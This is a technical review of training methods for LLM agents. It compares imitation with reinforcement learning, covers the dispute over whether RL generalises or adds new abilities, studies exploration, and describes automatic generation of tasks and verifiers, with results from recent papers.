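A model that can't write a valid command can't finish a task. *MAG* (2026) describes a web agent whose base model produced an executable step only 14% to 19% of the time, depending on how it pointed to things on the screen. After imitation on 3,000 to 4,000 recorded steps, the figure was about 97%. If one malformed step ended an attempt, the chance of getting through a ten-step task without one would be about 6 in 100 million at 19%, and 74% at 97%. Imitation barely changed how many tasks the agent completed, and its competence came from the reinforcement learning that followed. One version got slightly worse after imitation because it learned to announce too early that it had finished.

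*Customer-Agent* (2026) starts with demonstrations for the same reason, that exploration takes too many resources when a model struggles to write code its tools can run. In *ImagineAgent* (2026), the team first tried reinforcement learning alone, but the model called its tools less and less often as training went on, so it could learn little about how to use them.

Demonstrations can also target tasks that would give reinforcement learning no signal. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) trained a model for planning and scheduling problems on 1,410 checked demonstrations before GRPO, using only 25 updates. Of these demonstrations, 405 came from problems that the base model had never solved.

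However, the wrong demonstrations can be no better than none. *ASTER* (2026) compared several starting points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already reasoned well. When the demonstrations contained only a few short tool calls, the model learned to use its tools for shallow checks, and after reinforcement learning it did no better than a copy that had not been trained on demonstrations. Similarly, *EvoCUA* had found that too many demonstrations made its agent harder to improve later.

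### How developers combined the two in 2026

Most published recipes come from developers who release their models' weights. None of the large models in the table below was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Imitation before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | fine-tuning with many agent and coding trajectories | reasoning, then agent tasks, then general behaviour | distillation from versions saved at earlier stages |
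| DeepSeek-V4 | fine-tuning of each specialist | GRPO for each specialist | distillation into one model |
| Kimi K3 | fine-tuning | nine specialists | distillation into one model |
| K2-Horizon, 375B | agent trajectories in mid-training | five specialists | merging, then fine-tuning |

The demonstrations in these recipes often come from models trained by reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its developers used rejection sampling and expert models trained by reinforcement learning to improve the fine-tuning data. So an imitation stage in such a pipeline doesn't imply that people wrote the actions.

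In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reinforcement learning comes before distillation. The developers trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. They then used on-policy distillation to train a single model from more than ten of these teachers, which replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. They compared the student with its teachers on every possible next token, because using only the token the student wrote took less computation but gave a noisy estimate and often made training unstable.

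*Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. A separate set of research notes on the release, also titled *Kimi K3*, describes fine-tuning, then training nine experts with reinforcement learning, then distillation from several teachers. In both recipes, developers can get a teacher for the strongest model available by using reinforcement learning to make a copy of that model better at one kind of task.

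In *K2-Horizon* (2026), fine-tuning comes last. The developers first add agent trajectories during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen data. They then train five copies of the model as experts with reinforcement learning and merge their weights. Finally, they fine-tune the merged model on demonstrations to fix remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats for giving commands. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6, or 65% of the combined time. The five experts trained in parallel, so these running times don't show which stage used more computing power.

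Two other reports suggest that imitation can do more than prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that solved 69% of SWE-bench Verified after light fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that its model, before any reinforcement learning, beat the public GLM-4.5-Air, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, on instruction-following and competition maths but lost to it on a science test. Neither result isolates the effect of imitation, because the models also differed in other training data, but both show that a model can perform well before reinforcement learning.

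*Rufus-Air* also warns that reinforcement learning on agent tasks adds costs outside the GPU cluster. Each coding attempt needs its own isolated computer that keeps its files until the attempt ends, and the tools and tests run on CPUs. DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of such environments at once.

### Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

The arguments for reinforcement learning (RL) include lower costs and fewer demonstrations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that RL also teaches skills that carry over to new situations, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), their term for imitation, teaches a model to repeat its training data.

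One task was a card game in which a model combines four numbers to make 24, and the other was navigation through photographed streets. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the route to other cities. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same amount of computation.

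| What changed in the test | Start | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

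The rows on direction words give the share of correct steps, and the others give success rates. Imitation made the model worse in every test, and reinforcement learning made it better. But the gains with new card values were small and depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. In the text version, the gain was 6 points with ten tries and half a point with one.

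The collapse to 1.3% may have a narrow cause. Every navigation example used the same instructions and the same eight compass words, so the model could ignore the instructions and still do well in training, but in the test a compass word is never correct. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the failure to such fixed prompts. When they varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the demonstrations, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests of new instructions and harder problems.

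*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects to the comparisons themselves, pointing out that many used demonstrations of uneven quality or small, early models, and that some measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that there is a gap but looks for its cause in the data, and proposes to close it by filtering the demonstrations.

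In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gap in generalisation between reinforcement learning and imitation comes from the amount and variety of data. Reinforcement learning generates many attempts at every problem, while a typical set of demonstrations contains far fewer. Imitation generalised much better when it had as many correct attempts to learn from as reinforcement learning did. When they matched the total number of attempts, including failed ones that were not used as demonstrations, the two methods generalised equally well. Imitation generalised better than reinforcement learning when its demonstrations came from a careful mix of sources instead of one larger model.

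These replies support using the imitation loss, but not relying on scarce expert recordings. Matching reinforcement learning this way still requires generating and checking just as many attempts. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad as a claim about the two methods, although it describes well what happens when a model trains for a long time on uniform demonstrations.

The evidence in this dispute also comes mostly from reasoning problems, which the model answers without interacting with an environment. For agents, the results vary with the setting. GRPO hardly improved the software agents in the DAgger experiments, where there were few training tasks, but it substantially raised success rates on unseen ALFWorld and WebShop tasks.

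### When an agent needs demonstrations first

A developer can check whether reinforcement learning is likely to work before paying for any expert demonstrations. The model attempts each training task eight times, and the developer counts the tasks with both successes and failures. If there are many, reinforcement learning can start at once. If there are few but they include easier versions of the other tasks, it may still work, as it did for the three-layer tasks in TextCraft. If there are none, more practice of the same kind will mostly waste computing time.

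A model's size alone doesn't determine whether it can learn from outcomes without demonstrations. In the early-experience study, the released Llama-3.1-8B almost never succeeded in WebShop, and GRPO barely improved it unless imitation came first. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, went from a 5.2% success rate to 56.8% without any demonstrations in Feng and colleagues' version of WebShop. Its higher initial success rate may explain the difference, though the setups also differed.

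What the demonstrations should contain depends on why the model fails. When Chu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a Llama model without fine-tuning it first, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the verifier couldn't extract an answer from them. A few thousand examples of the right format can fix that. If the model writes valid commands but never solves a certain kind of task, as with the chemistry experiments in ScienceWorld, it needs either solutions to those tasks or easier tasks that lead up to them.

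Stopping the imitation stage early is also important. Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had been trained on imitation for too long, and it could not recover its ability to follow a new rule. In the failed examples, the model kept applying the old rule regardless of the instructions, so reinforcement learning had no better attempts to reinforce.

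## Whether trained agents explore

In reinforcement learning, exploration mostly means trying many answers to the same question, which happens because the agent's choices vary between attempts. An agent can also explore to learn how its environment works, for example by trying the buttons on an unfamiliar microwave before anyone asks it to heat a mug. Training an agent to complete tasks can make it worse at this second kind of exploration.

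### A hundred steps and no task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, placed agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the crafting game TextCraft without giving them a task. They told each agent to learn as much as it could about its surroundings in up to 100 steps. Its score, called exploration checkpoint coverage, is the share of a preset list of facts that it discovered:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{\text{checkpoints on the list}}.$$

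The checkpoints are places, objects and things the agent can do with the objects. If a kitchen has 20 checkpoints and the agent finds the room, finds six objects and opens one drawer, it scores 40%. A program awards points by matching text, and the agent gets credit for an action only if the action succeeds.

Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned, and a separate Qwen3-4B agent read the summary before attempting a task. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the summary added to the second agent's success rate. The other columns show coverage in percent.

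| Exploring agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average | Effect of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on tasks | 11.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO on tasks | 32.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 33.7 | 22.1 | 30.9 | −1.7 |
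| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 | 38.7 | 57.6 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Ye and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on tasks, and the average coverage of both fell. The models stopping early explains only part of the drop, because in ALFWorld Qwen3-4B took more steps after training (35.5, up from 19.2) and still discovered slightly less. Claude Opus 4.5 explored broadly, so a language model can do this, but the result doesn't show which part of its training was responsible.

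Summaries helped only when they came from the two models with the highest coverage. Among the models with low coverage, coverage predicts the usefulness of summaries poorly, since the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B discovered less than the original model but its summaries did less harm.

A likely cause of the narrowing is that a task reward gives the agent no reason to look at anything it doesn't need. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly concludes that agents miss details because developers train them to finish in few steps, and that missing details limits them more than failing to recall what they saw. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a task-trained agent looked around a bedroom once and declared itself done. Its summary contained only general knowledge about households and a remark that it needed to explore.

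### Rewarding discovery

Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward. The agent made one attempt at exploring for every five attempts at a task. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates in percent. The last column gives the rates when the agent explored before it received its task.

| Reward in training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average | Average, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
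| No training | 30.9 | 5.2 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Task success | 84.6 | 54.9 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Coverage | 49.7 | 26.1 | 70.3 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 90.5 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Adding the coverage reward raised the average from 73.9% to 77.2% when the agent acted directly, although the ScienceWorld score hardly changed. Exploring first raised the average to 79.5% but required extra steps. The balance between the two rewards also matters. When the agent made three exploration attempts for every task attempt, its ALFWorld success rate was 82.7%, lower than with the task reward alone.

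The combined training also changed how agents failed. In failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. In one kitchen, a task-trained agent had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. It tried to cool the mug while standing away from the refrigerator, got the reply that nothing had happened, and repeated the command until its 100 steps ran out. The agent trained with both rewards had already explored the kitchen and finished in seven steps.

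The coverage reward depends on human knowledge. A program extracts the checkpoints from the simulator's internal state, but Ye and colleagues chose the categories and added a relevance filter. In ALFWorld, the listed objects are containers and items that matter for the tasks, so the reward gives the agent information about what it will need later. That information may be one reason coverage alone doubled the success rate, and practice at writing valid commands may be another. On a live website, developers can't read out a complete internal state, so they would have to write the checkpoints themselves or find a different measure.

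### Why sampling stays close to familiar behaviour

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in these methods comes mainly from the random choice of tokens. Developers adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $\lambda$ is

$$p_i(\lambda) = \frac{p_i^{1/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\lambda}}.$$

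Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the model picks the rarest token about seven times as often. But the higher temperature applies at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. Suppose a command has 20 tokens, and at each position the model picks the right token with probability 0.99 at temperature 1 and otherwise picks a single wrong one. Then 82% of its commands are valid at temperature 1 and only 15% at temperature 2.

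Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compare reinforcement learning for language models with programs that learned Go or Atari games from scratch. Those programs could start with random moves because they had few to choose from. Random text almost never solves a problem, so a language model needs its pretraining to earn any reward at all. But pretraining also limits what the model explores. Most text that the model is unlikely to produce is nonsense and earns no reward, so training makes it even less likely.

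Different tokens can also lead to the same result. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), a phone agent had to save a note as a .txt file, which required opening a menu of file types. In 16 samples from the same screen, it tapped slightly different spots on the file name and never opened the menu.

Longer training can narrow the search further. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports that continued reinforcement learning pushes a model towards one standard solution per problem. Imitation can have a similar effect. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), models fine-tuned on board games lost more variety than their accuracy required, and training on several equally good moves per position only partly prevented the loss.

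### The dispute over new abilities

If an agent mostly samples what it already does, reinforcement learning might only make its existing successes more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it for one problem, they make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

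The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or about 79%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@$k$ for large $k$. Suppose the original model solves every problem in 10% of attempts, while the trained one solves half the problems in 80% of attempts and never solves the rest. Training has raised pass@1 from 10% to 40% but cut pass@64 from 99.9% to 50%.

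Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a milder form, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition maths and measured it on the training problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Given many attempts, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 maths competition. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-maths problems it had solved. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the model's successes.

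Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$ they tested. On this evidence, expert demonstrations could add abilities that the model's own practice did not. They suggest that practice over many turns, with feedback from an environment, might do better.

In a 2025 reply, Nvidia researchers argued that prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) on varied tasks can produce solutions the original model doesn't reach even in many attempts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, describes findings on both sides, including trained models that produced solutions absent from the base model.

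Results from 2026 are also mixed:

- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school-maths problems that it had previously got wrong when always choosing its most probable token. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did produce a modest improvement in reasoning.
- *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points, while the original solved more problems at pass@64. The test had only 30 problems.
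- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model improved from 58.0% to 61.3% at pass@1 and from 94.5% to 96.9% at pass@256. They still interpret this as sharpening, because the original model could already solve nearly everything and its internal signals of reasoning mistakes grew no clearer.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), the range of strategies a model started with determined how far it could improve. Models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards levelled off at about 60% and 50%, respectively, on harder problems. When a model had learned both, reinforcement learning taught it to choose the one that suited the problem.

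### The same question for agents

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. They used 200 training questions for both GRPO and imitation, and built the demonstrations from the dataset's notes on which facts support each answer. The hardest test questions needed two searches in sequence, such as one to identify a film's director and another to find the director's nationality.

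Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original agent solved 77, the imitator 73 and the GRPO agent 81. On a single attempt, the GRPO agent succeeded slightly less often than the original, 33.5% of the time compared with 36.3%, so training had not simply made existing successes more frequent. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

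The GRPO agent solved five questions that the original agent did not, and the original solved one that the GRPO agent did not. This is weak evidence that GRPO expanded the set of questions the agent can solve, because two equally able agents would show a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and imitation is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine questions that the imitator did not, and the imitator solved one that the GRPO agent did not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitator also tried far fewer different sequences of searches, averaging 15 in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original agent and 46 for the GRPO agent.

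A bonus for retrieving new combinations of pages didn't help. The agent trained with it correctly answered four questions that the original got wrong, but missed three that the original got right. Searching more widely is of little use unless the agent also learns to draw the right answer from what it finds, and Zhai and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's effect to this learning.

### How often a rare action has to succeed

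Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles, so they knew exactly how often each action appeared in the training data. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work.

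Most runs of GRPO with small groups learned this switch when it appeared in one of every 23 such decisions in the training games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most one in 232. These runs instead cut the switch's probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Whether a run succeeded depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to contain a win with the new action. If an attempt in group $g$ has a chance $q_g$ of such a win and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number is

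$$\sum_g \left[1 - (1-q_g)^N\right].$$

A run with about 35 successful groups had an even chance of learning the switch. The chance was one in ten with 10 successful groups and nine in ten with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had previously been too rare. If the same threshold held elsewhere, learning an action that wins in 0.1% of attempts would take about 4,400 groups of eight, or 35,000 attempts. The threshold comes from one puzzle world and models of at most 85 million parameters, so the figure for a real agent could be very different.

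In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during practice, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of changing tools after failures. Reinforcing an existing habit can therefore let an agent solve a task it had never solved, so training can sharpen existing abilities and produce new ones at the same time. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts, since even random text would eventually contain a solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge.

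### Choosing a strategy before an action

Szot and colleagues try to make rare successes more common by varying the agent's plans instead of its individual actions. In their method, Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), the agent writes a short strategy before each action, such as opening the menu of file types. Two techniques make the strategies more varied during training:

- The agent writes the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one, so the plan can be unusual while the command stays valid.
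- The agent sometimes sees the strategies from an earlier attempt at the same task. If that attempt failed, the prompt asks for a criticism and a different strategy. If it succeeded, the prompt asks for a new strategy inspired by it.

Agents using SGE tapped several parts of the phone screen, including the menu they needed. Many of the other taps were wrong, but GRPO can learn from a group of attempts even if only one succeeds.

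The original 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of the 606 hard programming problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. It succeeded in 64% of single attempts after training with ordinary GRPO and 73% after training with SGE. An agent's average success rate can't exceed the share of problems it can solve, so the SGE agent must have solved at least 4% of the problems, or about 24, that the original model failed in all 2,048 attempts. This is stronger evidence of new abilities than Zhai and colleagues' five questions.

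The gains carried over to unseen tasks, where the table shows success rates in percent on single attempts.

| Environment | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| AndroidWorld, phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Language Rearrangement, household chores | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| AppWorld, calling the functions of simulated apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

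The GRPO agents also wrote a strategy before acting, so SGE's lead comes from the varied temperatures and the use of earlier attempts. On programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times, showing it failed strategies helped more than showing it successful ones. But a 600-million-parameter model still scored close to zero with SGE. The method needs no expert, but it needs a way to check the outcome and a model that can already produce sensible alternatives. Writing a strategy at every step also slows the agent down.

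### Sending small networks ahead

A language model is an expensive explorer because every action takes many passes through billions of weights. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore give the early exploration to networks with about 10,000 weights. Their method, SCOUT, has three stages:

1. A small network, the scout, learns a game by reinforcement learning. It reads the state of the game as numbers and chooses from a short list of moves.
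2. A program turns the scout's games into text, leaving the agent's thoughts blank, and the language model learns to imitate them.
3. The language model practises the game itself with PPO, this time writing thoughts before its moves.

Wang and colleagues tested SCOUT on six games in ten versions, including a 4×4 Sudoku and a small Rubik's cube scrambled with three turns. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for Qwen2.5-3B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

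| Training | Sudoku | Cube, three turns | Average of all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| PPO without a scout | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Imitating the scout | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Imitating the scout, then PPO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no training on the games | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Imitation produced nearly all of the gain on the cube, while in Sudoku it gave the model enough early successes for PPO to produce the remaining gain. Training on the cube took 9.6 GPU-hours with SCOUT and 24 with PPO alone. The scout needed about ten minutes on ordinary processors.

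The language model can also outperform its scout. When Wang and colleagues stopped a scout's training after a tenth of the usual time, the scout solved 55% of Sudokus, but the language model whose training started from the scout's games solved 98%. The scout replaces the expert here, and it learned only from its own attempts.

SCOUT depends on games that a tiny network can learn. Scouts also learned from images in two of the games, but every game had a small set of moves and a reward that a program could calculate. A scout with 10,000 weights can't read a web page or write a program, so the language model still has to explore for itself in most of the work that companies want from agents.

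## Tasks and environments that no person writes by hand

A language model that explores a website or a code repository needs tasks to attempt, a verifier for each task, and an environment that developers can restart after every attempt. In most of the methods so far, people supplied all three. Removing expert demonstrations does not reduce this work and can add to it, because practice requires many tasks. AgentEvol, for example, used 20,509 task instructions.

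Writing a good task can take longer than demonstrating one. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark whose designers spent more than 1,800 hours on about 360 computer tasks, or about five hours per task. AgentNet's annotators completed about ten demonstrations an hour, so writing one benchmark task took as long as recording about fifty demonstrations. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written command-line tasks and successful trajectories cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per task. An agent can attempt the same task many times, which spreads out the time and money spent writing it, but developers still have a strong reason to let models write the tasks.

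### Acting first and writing the instruction afterwards

Models often propose impossible tasks, as Fara-7B's developers found. One remedy is to let an agent explore a website without any instruction, then have a model read the record and write an instruction that the agent's actions would satisfy. If the agent opened the account page and looked through past orders, the instruction might be to find the most recent cancelled order. Wang and colleagues describe this approach in NNetNav and OS-Genesis, both from 2024, and in Explorer, from 2025. Learn-by-Interact, also from 2025, belongs to the wider group of methods that train agents on instructions no person wrote.

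Wang and colleagues use the same idea in their own system, UI-Simulator:

1. A teacher model looks at the opening screen and proposes a small goal, such as going to the account page.
2. It acts until it judges the goal complete, then proposes another that suits the new screen, such as checking the order history.
3. When it has finished something coherent, it stops. A model summarises the actions and turns the summary into a user's instruction.
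4. The teacher rewrites its reasoning at every step to fit the instruction, and a filter removes attempts with invalid or pointless actions.

The small goals keep the exploration varied. Without them, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements on the screen. A student trained on that data solved 1.7% of WebArena tasks, compared with 6.4% when the teacher used small goals.

Success rates on WebArena were low for every method in this comparison. The released Llama-3-8B solved 2.3% of the 812 tasks. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, training on NNetNav's data raised this to 4.8%, and training on OS-Genesis's data instead raised it to 6.2%.

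An instruction written after the actions is feasible if it describes them accurately, but it may not resemble what users want. This approach produces demonstrations as well as tasks. In UI-Simulator, the student imitates the teacher's actions, so the method depends on a teacher that can already operate a website. The student's reasoning comes from explanations that the teacher wrote after acting.

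### Setting a task together with its test

An agent that learns by practising a task needs a verifier more than a demonstration. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. As the challenger, it tries out the available tools and then writes tasks. As the executor, it attempts the tasks and trains on its successes.

The challenger writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution, and three examples of failure. A task is kept only if the check accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. For customer service tasks at an online shop, 47.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's proposals had a check that ran. Only 9.5% also had a solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition. At that rate, a set of 800 tasks takes about 15,000 proposals.

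The filter uses failure examples because requiring only an example solution can make the collection worse. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed checks accept anything, and 5 of the other 95 come with a solution that passes. Keeping every task whose solution passes leaves ten tasks, half of them with a useless check. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they inspected 50 attempts for each version of the filter. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks but let through more overly lenient checks, some of which passed an agent that had done nothing.

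With the failure examples added, they found no attempt in a sample of 50 that passed without fulfilling the instruction, though a sample that small can't rule out a few percent of such attempts. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the instruction left out necessary information. One task was to help return "one of my latest orders", with no indication of which order.

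The table shows success rates in percent on existing test tasks. In the comparison method, the model proposes tasks from the opening information alone and judges its own attempts.

| Environment | Before training | Proposing and judging without tests | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Shop customer service | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
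| Airline customer service | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the gain. The tests matter most when the agent learns from its own attempts. When the student instead imitated a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the generated tasks, the comparison method reached 30.1% and Self-Challenging 32.2%. Imitation used all the larger model's attempts, successful or not, so errors in the tests had no effect.

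As in the AgentGym experiments, new tasks helped more than repeated attempts. With only 200 calculation tasks, extra attempts improved performance on those tasks but slightly lowered test performance. With 800 tasks, extra attempts improved both. People still supplied the tools, the databases behind them and the prompt that explains what a task must contain.

AgentEvolver, also from 2025, depends more on a strong model. Lei and colleagues group it with methods that use stronger teachers to collect interactions, write instructions and build verifiers.

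### Tasks that grow from their solutions

Li and colleagues make tasks harder in small stages so that a model can write tasks, with solutions, that are harder than it could otherwise solve. Their generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, starts with a working command-line task and extends its reference solution, for example by adding another tool or an intermediate file. It then updates the environment, verifier and instruction to match. The new solution has to pass the verifier in a fresh copy of the environment, and the verifier may test only what the instruction states or the agent can discover. Accepted tasks become the starting points for the next round.

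Fifteen rounds turned 639 tasks into 37,484, at about five cents each, or roughly $1,900 in total. The median solution grew from 67 lines to 374. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first round's tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of the last round's, although it had written them all. When writing a task, the model starts from an existing solution and adds one piece, but when solving one, it has to find the whole sequence.

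Low success rates can also mean that tasks are unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% of the last round's tasks under the strictest scoring, so at least some of them can be solved without seeing the reference solution. Training on the tasks with PPO raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 41.2% to 49.4%.

The process started with tasks from TerminalWorld, a collection based on records of real command-line work. The generator chose each change to a task from a list of 40 types. No person wrote or edited the tasks it produced.

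### Using a state already reached as the goal

All three approaches so far need a language model to write instructions, which can be vague or wrong. State2State, which Lei and colleagues compared against early experience as a baseline, uses no instructions. The agent receives an observation from an earlier exploration and has to reproduce it.

1. A program explores the environment by choosing random valid actions. In ALFWorld it made 5,120 trajectories of up to 500 steps.
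2. A filter removes error messages and other uninformative observations, then selects a varied set of targets.
3. The program replays the actions that led to each target three times from the same starting state. It keeps the target only if they lead there every time.
4. The agent starts from that state, sees the target and tries to reach it. It is free to take a different route.
5. After each action, a program compares the new observation $o_t$ with the target $o^*$ and gives the reward

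$$r_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o_t \text{ matches } o^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In ALFWorld, a target might be the message that appears after heating a potato in the microwave. The agent has to find the potato, pick it up and take it to the microwave, none of which appear in the target. Some ScienceWorld targets are harder, such as an inventory in which two light bulbs have particular electrical connections. The verifier checks for an exact match, ignoring minor formatting differences, so it needs no judgment or human-written test. But an observation describes only part of the environment, so the message about the potato would be the same even if the agent had left every cupboard open.

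Lei and colleagues collected 4,256 such tasks in ALFWorld and 8,000 in ScienceWorld, and trained the agent on them with GRPO for 80 steps. They discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since those give no training signal. The agent then trained on the environment's ordinary tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

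| Training | Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 23.6 | 75.2 | 31.5 |
| State2State alone | 44.9 | 21.0 | 77.2 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary tasks alone | 86.1 | 49.6 | 92.4 | 52.1 |
| State2State, then ordinary tasks | 92.0 | 55.5 | 97.5 | 56.0 |

State2State alone is a poor substitute for practice on real tasks. It lowered the smaller model's ScienceWorld score, and although the larger model improved slightly overall in ALFWorld, its score on familiar tasks fell from 74.3% to 70.0%. State2State did help in all four settings when used as preparation for ordinary reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, it raised the larger model's score from 92.4% to 97.5%, eliminating about two thirds of the remaining failures.

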